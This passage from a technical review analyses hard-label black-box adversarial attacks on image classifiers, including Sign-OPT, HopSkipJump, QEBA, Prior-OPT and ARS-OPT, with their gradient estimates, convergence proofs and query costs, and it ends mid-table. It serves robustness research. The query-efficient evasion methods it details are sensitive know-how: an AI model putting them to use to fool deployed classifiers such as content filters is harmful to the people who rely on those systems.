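Sign-OPT then replaces θ with θ − ηĝ, using OPT's line search to choose η, and measures g along the new ray by binary search. This measurement takes many queries, but Sign-OPT needs it only for its current and candidate rays, while OPT also needs it for every random change. An untargeted attack starts from the best of 100 random directions.

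In their tests of Sign-OPT, Cheng and colleagues found that Q did not affect the attack's final distortion. Small values made the estimates noisy and slowed convergence, while large values required more queries per estimate, so they chose Q = 200. They also added the one-query test to ZO-SignSGD, an older method that keeps only the sign of each entry of its gradient estimate. This reduced its query count too, although Sign-OPT remained more efficient. Much of the reduction in queries therefore comes from the test rather than the rest of the algorithm.

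### What the missing sizes cost

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write that Sign-OPT sacrifices precision in the gradient. This is true for a given set of directions, but the loss is moderate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* contains a proof that, for Q random directions perpendicular to one another, the squared cosine between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true gradient of g has the expected value

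(1/d) · (2(Q − 1)/π + 1).

If the attacker knew the exact slopes instead of only their signs, the best combination of the same Q directions would have an expected squared cosine of Q/d. When Q is large, using only the signs gives about 2/π, or 64%, of that value, and the attacker can make up for the loss by using about 1.6 times as many directions.

The number of queries per direction falls by much more than that. On a CIFAR-10 image, 20 exact slopes give a cosine of about 0.08, and 200 signs give about 0.20. If one measurement of g takes 20 queries, the 20 slopes take 400 queries, twice as many as the 200 signs.

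Signs also contain no information about how steep g is. In the example, Sign-OPT's estimate from the single change along x₂ is (0, −1), whether the true slope is −10 or −0.1. This hardly matters for a plain descent step, because the line search sets the step's length, but it matters more for methods that combine estimates from several iterations.

ARS-OPT, a December 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to the search by keeping a running record of past gradients. To do this, it needs both the one-query test and binary search. It uses the test to find a direction v, then measures g along θ + βv by binary search and multiplies v by the resulting slope. Because v captures only part of the gradient, the product is too short on average, so the attack multiplies it by d/(2(Q − 1)/π + 1) before adding it to the record. This factor is about 24 for a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions.

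### Fitting a vector to the signs

Averaging is not the only way to turn signs into a direction. Each answer says on which side of a plane the gradient of g lies: if g rises along u, the gradient has a positive product with u, and if g falls, a negative one. SVM-OPT, a variant from the *Sign-OPT* paper, looks for a vector that agrees with all the answers at once. With y_q as the observed sign for u_q, it solves

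minimise ‖z‖² subject to y_q (z · u_q) ≥ 1 for every q,

and uses z as the gradient estimate. This is the problem that a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes of points, solves without allowing any errors. The paper prints the constraint as z · u_q ≥ y_q, which must be a slip. If every sign were negative, z = 0 would satisfy it.

For example, at θ = (1, 0), small changes along (0, 1) and (1, 1) both reduce g, so both signs are −1. Sign-OPT averages the signed directions to get (−0.5, −1). The shortest vector that satisfies both constraints is (0, −1), which points in the same direction as the true gradient, (0, −10). The constraint from (1, 1) doesn't affect this result, because (0, −1) already satisfies it. The extra component in Sign-OPT's average is harmless here, because it lies along θ and only changes θ's length.

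On images, Sign-OPT and SVM-OPT performed almost identically in every setting that Cheng and colleagues tried, probably because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the directions have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, the shortest z is Σ y_q u_q, which is Sign-OPT's estimate apart from its length. In 3,072 dimensions, 200 random directions are close to this case, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 between any two, so the fitted vector and the average can differ only slightly. In a later test in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, SVM-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack on an ImageNet model, with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 5.1 against 4.6.

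### How the estimate differs from HopSkipJump's

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both query random changes near a boundary point and add up the directions according to the labels. Let θ have length 1, and let x_t = x* + g(θ)θ be the boundary point on its ray. The two estimates then compare as follows:

| | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | x_t + δu | x* + g(θ)(θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖ |
| Held fixed | distance δ from x_t | distance g(θ) from x* |
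| Average of | φu | −φu |
| Gradient estimated | ∇S | ∇g |

HopSkipJump's probes lie on a small sphere around the boundary point, while Sign-OPT's lie near that point on a much larger sphere around x*. A small patch of a large sphere is almost flat, so for small β a Sign-OPT probe is close to x_t + g(θ)βu′, where u′ is u without its component along the ray. This is a HopSkipJump probe of length about g(θ)β with the movement along the ray removed.

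In the example, with u = (0, 1) and β = 0.1, Sign-OPT queries (4.975, 0.498), while HopSkipJump with δ = 0.5 queries (5, 0.5). The two points are 0.025 apart. If β and δ are both ten times smaller, the gap is a hundred times smaller, about 0.00025.

When u = (1, 0), HopSkipJump's probe moves outwards along the ray and becomes adversarial, but Sign-OPT's change only lengthens θ, so its probe stays at the boundary point. The average over four probes along the axes is (0.5, 0.5) for HopSkipJump and, after reversing the sign, (0, 0.5) for Sign-OPT.

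The differentiability theorem from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* leads to an exact relation between the two targets. For θ of length 1,

∇g(θ) = −(g(θ)/(∇S · θ)) · (∇S − (∇S · θ)θ),

with ∇S taken at the boundary point. In the example this gives −5 · (0, 2) = (0, −10). The bracket contains the part of ∇S that is perpendicular to the ray, so Sign-OPT's descent direction −∇g points along this sideways part. HopSkipJump estimates the whole of ∇S. But movement along the ray does not turn the ray, and the projection back towards x* cancels it. In effect, both attacks try to turn the ray in the same direction.

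On a flat boundary, with very small changes, the two attacks get contradictory answers for a share (90° − ψ)/180° of the random directions, where ψ is the angle between the ray and ∇S. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. At a boundary point at distance 50, the ray runs almost parallel to the boundary, and the answers conflict for only 0.6% of directions. At distance 2, they conflict for about 17%.

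This gives Sign-OPT an advantage late in the attack. As the ray approaches the shortest route to the boundary, HopSkipJump's labels increasingly reflect movement along the ray, which the projection then cancels. Sign-OPT's labels depend only on sideways movement. For equal numbers of probes on a flat boundary, the useful sideways part of Sign-OPT's average is 1/sin ψ times as large as HopSkipJump's, while the noise is the same. This factor is about 1 at distance 50, 1.15 at distance 2 and 2.4 at distance 1.1. Sign-OPT needs a small β and an accurate value of g to benefit. Its sphere curves back towards x*, so a larger β near the minimum would put almost every probe on the non-adversarial side.

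### The claim about variance

Cheng and colleagues offer another explanation for why HopSkipJump succeeds faster than Sign-OPT but ends with a larger distortion. They attribute this to HopSkipJump's one-point estimate, which is unbiased but has a larger variance than Sign-OPT's two-point estimate.

The terms "one-point" and "two-point" come from zeroth-order optimisation of real-valued functions. A one-point estimate of the gradient is f(x + μu)u/μ, and a two-point estimate is [f(x + μu) − f(x)]u/μ. Take f(x) = 100 + x at x = 0, with μ = 0.01 and u equal to +1 or −1. The one-point estimate is then either 10,001 or −9,999. These average to the correct slope of 1, but each is off by 10,000. The two-point estimate is 1 in both cases. Liu and colleagues note in their primer on zeroth-order optimisation that the one-point form is uncommon in practice because of its high variance. Ma and Huang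 (2025) proved in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* that a one-point version of their estimator can have infinite variance.

The argument does not carry over to HopSkipJump. The problem in the example arises because dividing by μ magnifies the large constant 100. HopSkipJump adds up labels of +1 and −1 and never divides by the probe length, so it avoids this magnification. Since S(x_t) = 0 at the boundary, its label φ(x_t + δu) is also the sign of a difference, S(x_t + δu) − S(x_t). Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both locate a reference point on the boundary once, by binary search, and then use one query per direction to compare other points with it.

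A direct calculation confirms this. If the directions have length 1 and the boundary is flat, each term in HopSkipJump's average has a variance of 1 − 2/(πd), and Sign-OPT's terms have nearly the same variance. If the reference point lies slightly inside the adversarial region, HopSkipJump's estimate should have the lower variance, because Sign-OPT in its published form does not subtract the mean label. The name "one-point" may have caused the confusion, since Chen and colleagues use it in their theorem about the mean label.

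The measurements in the *Sign-OPT* paper do not support the claim either. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and in some cases reached a slightly smaller distortion. A noisier estimate should slow an attack from the beginning, so higher variance cannot explain HopSkipJump's early lead.

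A simpler explanation for HopSkipJump's early lead is that an untargeted Sign-OPT attack first uses queries to compare 100 random directions. This start probably contributes more to the lead than the gradient estimate does, judging by a comparison in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump had the lower mean distortion after 1,000 queries (37.8 against 51.1), but Sign-OPT had the lower after 10,000 (4.6 against 5.6). In targeted attacks, where both methods started from the same image, Sign-OPT was already ahead after 1,000 queries (55.9 against 61.5).

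## How many queries these attacks need

Researchers use "query complexity" for three different quantities: the number of iterations before an attack has nearly stopped improving, which the convergence theorems bound; the number of queries in a single iteration; and the number of queries needed to reach a given distortion. The last matters most in practice, and for these attacks the evidence on it comes from experiments. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the *Sign-OPT* paper, Cheng and colleagues write that OPT converges quickly but still needs a large number of queries per image, for example 20,000.

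### What the theorems count as success

The guarantees for OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump all concern stationary points. At a stationary point, the boundary distance has no slope, so turning the ray slightly in any direction brings no first-order gain. For OPT and Sign-OPT, this means that ∇g(θ) = 0. For HopSkipJump, it means that the ray from x* meets the boundary at a right angle, so that the angle ψ between the ray and ∇S is zero. These conditions are equivalent. If θ has length 1, the formula for ∇g in the previous section gives

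‖∇g(θ)‖ = g(θ) tan ψ.

In the running example, the ray along (1, 0) has g = 5 and tan ψ = 2, so the gradient has length 10. On a flat boundary, a ray is 1/cos ψ times as long as the shortest one, so when cos ψ = 0.99 the distortion is about 1% above the minimum.

A stationary point need not be the nearest boundary point, as the disc example showed. The size of ∇g also depends on the length of θ. Doubling θ leaves the adversarial image unchanged but halves ∇g, so the gradient is (0, −10) at (1, 0) and (0, −5) at (2, 0). A bound on ‖∇g‖ is therefore informative only if the length of θ stays fixed.

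### OPT's guarantee

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proved that OPT brings the average squared length of ∇g down to ρ² within O(d/ρ²) iterations. (They write δ for ρ, but δ already stands for HopSkipJump's probe length.) The O hides a factor that does not depend on d or ρ. The theorem has three conditions:

- The gradient of g changes by at most L_g·r between two directions a distance r apart.
- The change β in each slope estimate is at most of order ρ/(dL_g).
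- The error in each measurement of g is of order βρ².

The last condition is strict, but meeting it takes few extra queries. For a CIFAR-10 image with ρ = 0.1 and L_g = 1, and ignoring constant factors, β is about 0.00003 and the permitted error about 0.0000003. If the local search has narrowed the boundary to an interval of length 0.01, 15 more halvings are enough. The OPT experiments, however, use β = 0.005, about 150 times the theorem's limit in this example.

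The number of iterations is a bigger problem. Its leading term in the proof is 8(d + 4)L_gΔ/ρ², where Δ is the most by which g can fall. With Δ = 1, this is about 2.5 million iterations. The longest untargeted CIFAR-10 runs in the OPT paper averaged 133,662 queries, which is enough for a few hundred iterations. The theorem covers one random vector per iteration. Averaging 20, as OPT does, could cut the number of iterations by a factor of up to about 20, but each iteration would need 20 times as many slope measurements. So the theorem shows that OPT eventually gets close to a stationary point, but it doesn't explain how fast OPT is in practice.

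One line of the printed proof assumes without proof that the gradient is already small. For ρ below 1, bounding the effect of the measurement errors directly fills this gap, so the result still holds.

If g has kinks but its slope stays bounded, the guarantee weakens to O(d²/ρ³). This is larger by a factor of d/ρ, which is 30,720 in the CIFAR-10 example. If g jumps, as it does at the edge of the disc, neither guarantee applies.

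### Sign-OPT's guarantee

For Sign-OPT with T iterations and Q directions per estimate, Cheng and colleagues proved that

E‖∇g‖ = O(√d/√T + d/√Q).

They assume that the gradient of g changes smoothly, that its length never exceeds a constant σ, and that the noise in the gradient estimates has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The step size must be of order 1/(Q√(dT)) and β of order 1/(dT).

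The term √d/√T shrinks as the attack continues. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), it is about 1.75 after 1,000 iterations. But d/√Q does not depend on T. At the usual Q = 200, it is about 217 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 10,600 for an ImageNet photograph. To reduce it to 1, the attacker would need Q = d², which is 9.4 million queries per estimate even for CIFAR-10.

These figures ignore the constants, but including them doesn't seem to help. Following σ through the proof's variance bound suggests that the second term is about 2σd/√Q, or 434σ for CIFAR-10. The theorem would then allow a gradient 434 times as long as the maximum it assumes. The bound is therefore almost uninformative at practical values of Q.

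The weakness lies in the proof, not in the attack. By the exact result for perpendicular directions in the previous section, the squared cosine between Sign-OPT's estimate and ∇g averages about 1/24 for a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions. A short original calculation turns this result into a better guarantee. If a direction has a squared cosine of c² with the gradient, a step of the right length along it reduces g by at least c²‖∇g‖²/(2L_g). Since g can fall by at most Δ in total, the attack needs on average no more than

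2L_gΔ/(c²ρ²)

iterations to reach a gradient of length ρ. With L_g = Δ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 4,800 iterations, or 960,000 queries for the signs. This bound has no term that fails to shrink. The total number of sign queries is also almost independent of Q, because doubling Q roughly halves the number of iterations. The calculation assumes a very small β and an ideal line search, and it leaves out the queries that the line search uses.

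Xu and colleagues gave a faster rate for ARS-OPT, their version with momentum. Under what they call standard assumptions, its boundary distance after T iterations exceeds the smallest possible distance by O(1/T²) in expectation. Rates of this type normally require a convex function, and g cannot be convex unless it is constant. Along the directions (1, t) in the running example, g falls from 5 at t = 0 to 2.24 at t = 2, then rises again but never exceeds 2.5. A convex function that has begun to rise cannot level off like this. The rate may still describe the search close to a minimum, where g curves upwards in the sideways directions.

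### HopSkipJump's guarantee

The convergence theorem for HopSkipJump concerns an idealised version of the attack. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact gradient ∇S at every step and returns exactly to the boundary. The classifier has two classes, S is twice differentiable with a smoothly changing gradient, and the length of that gradient stays above some positive constant on the boundary. If the step length is ‖x_t − x*‖·t^(−q) with ½ < q < 1, then

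1 − cos ψ_t ≤ c·t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The best rate comes from a q just above ½, where the attack needs about four times as many iterations to halve the bound.

The algorithm uses q = ½, which the theorem excludes. The proof needs the sum of the squared factors, Σ t^(−2q), to stay finite so that the effects of curvature remain bounded. At q = ½, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but reaches only 4.5 after 50 iterations, so the mismatch probably matters little over a normal run. The printed proof also supports a slightly weaker claim than the theorem, because it bounds only the best point the attack has reached so far, not every later point.

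The assumption of an exact gradient is more serious. On ImageNet, an estimate from 100 labels has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, and the theorem does not cover such estimates. It also includes neither the number of probes nor any explicit dependence on d, so it cannot predict how many queries the attack needs. In the *Sign-OPT* paper, Cheng and colleagues write that HopSkipJump has no convergence rate analysis. This overlooks the theorem, but because the theorem assumes exact gradients, the claim is true of the attack that uses only labels.

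### Queries in one iteration

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) breaks each attack down into single queries that test the label and distance measurements. Each distance measurement is a whole search along a ray. With n random directions and m trial step sizes, OPT makes n + m + 1 distance measurements per iteration. Sign-OPT replaces n of these with single queries, leaving m + 1 distance measurements. HopSkipJump uses n single queries and two searches, one for the step length and one for the boundary.

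In attacks on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, distance measurements accounted for 98% of OPT's queries, 23% of Sign-OPT's and 7% of HopSkipJump's. If Sign-OPT used its standard 200 directions, about 60 of its roughly 260 queries per iteration measured distances. Even if HopSkipJump's binary search used no queries, the total would fall by only 7%, so any large saving has to come from making the probes more informative.

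### Distortion after a given number of queries

The original papers all tested their attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. Chen and colleagues used 100 correctly classified images, spread evenly over ten random classes, and stopped each attack after 25,000 queries. In the *Sign-OPT* paper, Cheng and colleagues used 100 random images and continued to at least 160,000 queries. Both tables give ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks:

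| Experiment | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | – | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | – | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | – | 0.84 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 4,000 | 209.63 | 83.85 | 23.19 | – |
| | 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.77 | 2.99 | – |
| | 160,000 | 4.62 | 4.27 | 1.21 | – |

All of these figures appear to be medians. The *Sign-OPT* paper labels its column an average, but its text describes the measure as a median. Where the paper reports a distortion of 2.99, exactly half of the images had a distortion below 3.0, which is consistent with a median.

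HopSkipJump had the lowest distortion at every budget in the first experiment. In the second, Sign-OPT was behind Guessing Smart, a version of the Boundary Attack with biased random steps, after 4,000 queries, when Guessing Smart had reached 16.69. Sign-OPT led after 30,000 and 160,000 queries. The order of the older attacks also depends on the number of queries. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, OPT was well ahead of the Boundary Attack after 5,000 queries but well behind it after 20,000.

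Targeted attacks were much harder. After 20,000 queries, the median distortions were 40.92 for the Boundary Attack, 53.78 for OPT and 10.95 for HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump's distortion was 13 times as large as in the untargeted case. Chen and colleagues note that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class may trap the attack in a bad local minimum.

Attacks on the smaller images of CIFAR-10 needed far fewer queries. In untargeted attacks on a residual network, HopSkipJump's median distortion was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. In targeted attacks, it matched the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack's distortion of 0.33 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

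The OPT paper, published in 2018, reports mean distortions instead. On 100 random ImageNet images, Cheng and colleagues obtained the following results by varying the stopping conditions:

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| OPT | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| | 237,342 | 3.11 |

OPT had a clear but modest advantage here, and a larger one on MNIST, where it needed roughly a third to a quarter of the Boundary Attack's queries. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, OPT ended slightly worse than the Boundary Attack, at 0.230 against 0.212, but it used fewer queries.

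These experiments date from 2018 and 2019, but in January 2026 Liu and colleagues still described gradient-estimation attacks as needing many queries and struggling in high dimensions, particularly under the ℓ∞ norm. OPT is an extreme case. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet experiment, its median ℓ∞ distortion fell only from 0.287 after 1,000 queries to 0.248 after 20,000, while HopSkipJump's fell from 0.057 to 0.007.

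### Why the papers disagree about OPT

OPT's ImageNet distortion was 5.26 after 20,000 queries in one paper, 16.77 after 30,000 in another, and 6.98 after an average of 71,100 in its own. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- *Mean or median.* A few difficult images can raise the mean a lot. If nine images end at a distortion of 1 and a tenth at 21, the median is 1 and the mean is 3.
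- *Stopping rule.* In the OPT paper, each image could use a different number of queries, and the table gives the average. The later papers compare all images at the same budget.
- *Starting point.* Chen and colleagues mixed more and more noise into the original until its label changed, which can give a fairly close start. The Boundary Attack had a median distortion of 36.86 after 1,000 queries in their experiment but 209.63 after 4,000 in the *Sign-OPT* paper. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger figure is a typical change of more than half the full range, so the attack had probably barely moved from a distant start.
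- *Images.* Ten random classes may be easier or harder than the whole validation set.
- *Implementation.* Both later papers used public code for OPT, which makes this a less likely cause, although versions and settings may have differed.

Reported distortions can differ between papers even for white-box attacks, which have no query budget. The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack had a distortion of 1.94 in the OPT paper and 1.51 in the *Sign-OPT* paper on the same pretrained network. Chen and colleagues give 0.96 for a targeted version, which should be harder. None of the papers varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

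Comparing numbers across papers can therefore be misleading. When researchers ran HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT under the same conditions, the two were close and Sign-OPT often finished slightly ahead. Yet the figures from separate papers, 0.84 after 20,000 queries for HopSkipJump and 2.99 after 30,000 for Sign-OPT, make HopSkipJump seem far better.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, proposes comparing two success rates only if they agree on whether "success" requires a wrong label, a limit on queries and a limit on distortion. It also objects to papers that report only a median distortion, because the median does not show how many attacks succeeded. This objection is weaker for attacks that start from an adversarial image and keep it adversarial throughout, since these always return a wrong label. But the median still does not show how much larger the distortion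 was for the worst half of the images.

### An independent comparison

Debenedetti and colleagues did not invent any of the four attacks, and they ran all of them on the same ResNet-50. They counted the queries needed to bring the median ℓ2 distortion on ImageNet down to 10, and the share of those queries that returned the original label:

| Attack | Share with the original label | Total queries |
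|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 9,731 |

HopSkipJump needed less than a fifth of OPT's queries, and Sign-OPT less than a third, which supports the main claim of both later papers. The Boundary Attack needed less than half as many queries as OPT, so the results do not support OPT's claimed advantage over it. However, a distortion of 10 is a fairly loose target, equivalent to a typical change of 6.6 in pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The comparison therefore favours attacks that make fast early progress, as HopSkipJump does.

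Debenedetti and colleagues also argue that the total is an incomplete measure of cost. If a classifier exists to filter out certain images, a query that it flags may lead to a suspended account, while one that passes costs almost nothing. They propose the measure

cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. In their ImageNet experiment, they treated the original label as the flagged one. If only flagged queries matter, OPT costs 1.3 times as much as the Boundary Attack instead of 2.1 times, but HopSkipJump remains the cheapest of the four. The true ratio of the two costs varies between systems, so they recommend reporting both counts.

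### Limits that apply to every attack

The theorems above give upper bounds for particular attacks. A lower bound would show how many queries any attack must use. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves lower bounds for a different task. The attacker knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power, but does not know the training set. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for changing every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q for which the rule can, with 99% probability, cause at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could.

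Their main theorem uses a counting argument. With two classes, q answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. If no single rule works on more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs about 20 queries, because 2²⁰ is about a million. An attack needs more queries when the decision boundary is less predictable.

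The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke consider points on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, has a boundary with many independent local pieces, and the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. If the boundary is a straight line, the attacker can locate it with two binary searches, however large the training set.

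They also studied a network with quadratic units that separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions. For a simplified model of its errors, they proved that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to d, with matching upper and lower bounds. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and expect about d² queries to be enough because roughly d² numbers describe its boundary.

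These results do not directly limit HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT, which start again for each image. But the same counting argument gives a bound for a single image if the boundary is flat and its orientation completely unknown. To get within twice the smallest distortion, the attacker must find a ray whose cosine with the gradient direction is at least 0.5. Any given ray satisfies this for at most a share 0.75^(d/2) of the possible orientations. Since q labels lead to at most 2^q different rays, a reliable attack needs about

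q ≥ (d/2)·log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.21d

queries. That is about 640 for a CIFAR-10 image and 31,000 for an ImageNet photograph, even if the attacker chooses each query in light of all the earlier answers. A single batch of HopSkipJump probes needs πd/6, or about 0.52d, to reach the same cosine on a flat boundary. So at this level of accuracy, no cleverer use of the labels could reduce the number of queries by more than a factor of about 2.5.

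Knowing something about the orientation in advance can reduce the number of queries much more. If the attacker knew that the gradient lay in a particular 1,000-dimensional subspace, the bound for an ImageNet photograph would fall from 31,000 queries to about 210.

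## Ways to reduce the number of queries

Several later attacks use the smoothness of image gradients or another model to predict the gradient direction before querying. Others make fuller use of the results of earlier queries, or search for a good direction by trial and error instead of estimating the gradient.

### Probing a smaller space

QEBA (Li et al., 2020) follows the same steps as HopSkipJump but draws its probes from an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional image space. It picks a random unit vector v in the smaller space and maps it to an image-sized direction u = Wv, where the n columns of the matrix W are mutually perpendicular unit vectors.

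When probes are drawn from an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the accuracy of the gradient estimate depends on n and on ρ, the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the gradient's full length. For B perpendicular probes, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is c√(B/d) in the full space and cρ√(B/n) in the subspace, where c is about 0.8 for large n. Reducing n increases √(B/n) but can reduce ρ.

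For ImageNet, Li and colleagues chose n = 9,408, a sixteenth of the 150,528 input dimensions. If half of the gradient's squared length lies in the subspace, ρ is about 0.71, and 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.06 instead of 0.02. Without the subspace, the same accuracy would take about 800 probes. (The paper gives ρ as 0.5 in this example, but the cosine would then be only 0.04, so the 0.5 probably refers to the squared length.)

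A subspace helps only if ρ² is greater than n/d, which is 6.25% here. A random subspace contains this share of the squared gradient on average, so it doesn't help, and a badly chosen one makes the estimate worse than HopSkipJump's. Even a good subspace can hurt late in an attack. If the boundary is flat, the nearest adversarial point within the subspace around x* is 1/ρ times as far from x* as the nearest one overall, or 41% farther in the example. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) also expected a subspace to raise the final distortion, but they considered the easier estimates more important when queries are scarce.

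Li and colleagues tried three ways of building the subspace. The first picks random values on a 56 × 56 grid for each colour and interpolates them to 224 × 224 pixels, which produces smooth images. The second uses the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. For the third, they computed gradients on five surrogate models and kept the 9,408 directions along which the gradients varied most.

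"QEBA: Query-Efficient Boundary-Based Blackbox Attack" tested the attack on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, with a different target class for each original. Within 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached an ℓ2 distortion of about 12.3 for 50% of the pairs, and QEBA for 74% to 76%, depending on the subspace. Within 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached a distortion of about 3.9 for 28% of the pairs, and QEBA for 66% to 70%. The subspace built from surrogate gradients did no better than the two simpler ones, so knowing that gradients are smooth was enough to choose an effective subspace.

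QEBA fixes the size of the subspace in advance. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, PSBA (Zhang et al., 2021) adjusts the size during the attack.

### Adding a guess from a surrogate model

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute the surrogate's gradient without querying the attacked model and use it as a guess at the attacked model's gradient. The quality of the guess is unknown, so it is hard to decide how much weight to give it. Earlier attacks, such as Guessing Smart, set the weight by hand. In 2025, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* introduced two extensions of Sign-OPT, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, and derived how accurately each estimates the gradient.

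Both begin in the same way:

1. Find the surrogate's own boundary distance λ along the current ray θ by binary search.
2. Differentiate the surrogate's margin at x* + λθ/‖θ‖ with respect to θ, holding λ fixed. The result is parallel to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, and it serves as the guess.
3. Draw Q − 1 random directions and adjust them so that they and the guess are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1.

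In a targeted attack, the ray may never reach the target class in the surrogate. The attack then computes the guess for another class that the ray does reach.

Prior-Sign-OPT treats the guess like any other direction. It uses one query to find whether g rises or falls along it, then sums all Q directions, each multiplied by its sign. Prior-OPT first combines only the random directions in this way. It then uses binary search to measure the slope of g along the combined direction and along the guess, and weights each by its slope. A poor guess has a slope close to zero, so it has little influence.

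The paper's formulas show how much the weighting matters. For a CIFAR-10 image and Q = 200, they give these typical cosines between the estimate and the true gradient:

| Cosine of the guess | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Prior-Sign-OPT does worst with a perfect guess because it gives the guess the same weight as 199 other directions, which add only noise. Prior-OPT improves on Sign-OPT once the guess has a cosine with the true gradient above about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for an ImageNet photograph. On ImageNet, a guess with a cosine of 0.1 is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400 signs.

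In experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, a surrogate helped more when it was similar to the attacked model. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-101, a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the mean ℓ2 distortion after 10,000 queries from 4.75 to 2.16. Against the Swin Transformer, the same surrogate reduced it only from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding a transformer surrogate, ConViT, reduced it to 4.90, and using five surrogates reduced it to 2.58.

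A poor guess from the surrogate did more harm than the formulas predict. In an untargeted attack on another vision transformer, Prior-OPT with the ResNet-50 surrogate ended at a distortion of 5.20, compared with 4.57 for Sign-OPT, which used no surrogate. In targeted attacks on the same model, the distortion after 20,000 queries was 11.07 for Prior-OPT and 8.27 for Sign-OPT. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate raised Prior-OPT's targeted distortion to 12.65.

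The formulas describe a single estimate with exact slopes, so they leave out measurement errors and the queries needed to measure those slopes. An attack with accurate estimates can still descend quickly into a poor local minimum. In targeted attacks, the guess may also be for the wrong class.

### Adding momentum

ARS-OPT, the December 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues, keeps its running record of past gradients in a vector m, alongside the current ray θ. Each iteration has three steps:

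1. Mix the two vectors into a lookahead direction θ̃ = (1 − τ)θ + τm, where τ is between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the gradient of g at θ̃ with the one-query test and binary search.
3. Take a short step from θ̃ to get the new θ, and update m with a scaled-up copy of the estimate.

Components that successive estimates share build up in m, while random errors tend to cancel. PARS-OPT uses the same method but adds surrogate guesses in step 2, weighted by their slopes as in Prior-OPT.

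The claimed rate of O(1/T²) applies to an idealised version of the algorithm and a smooth, convex g. Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove a slower rate of O((ln T)/T) for Sign-OPT. But g is not convex, and even if it were, the constants would make the faster rate uninformative for large images. Reworking the theorem for ARS-OPT shows that, even in the most favourable case, it guarantees that the excess distance halves only after about πd sign queries. That is about 9,700 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 840,000 for a 299 by 299 pixel photograph, whereas the ImageNet experiments stop at 20,000.

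The evidence for ARS-OPT therefore comes from experiments, where Xu and colleagues compared their methods with 13 earlier attacks. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distortion of some of these attacks over 1,000 ImageNet images, on the Swin Transformer and on Inception-v4, a convolutional network. The suffix "-S" marks sampling from a subspace with 9,408 dimensions, and Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT each use two surrogates.

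| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Same, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 | Same, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
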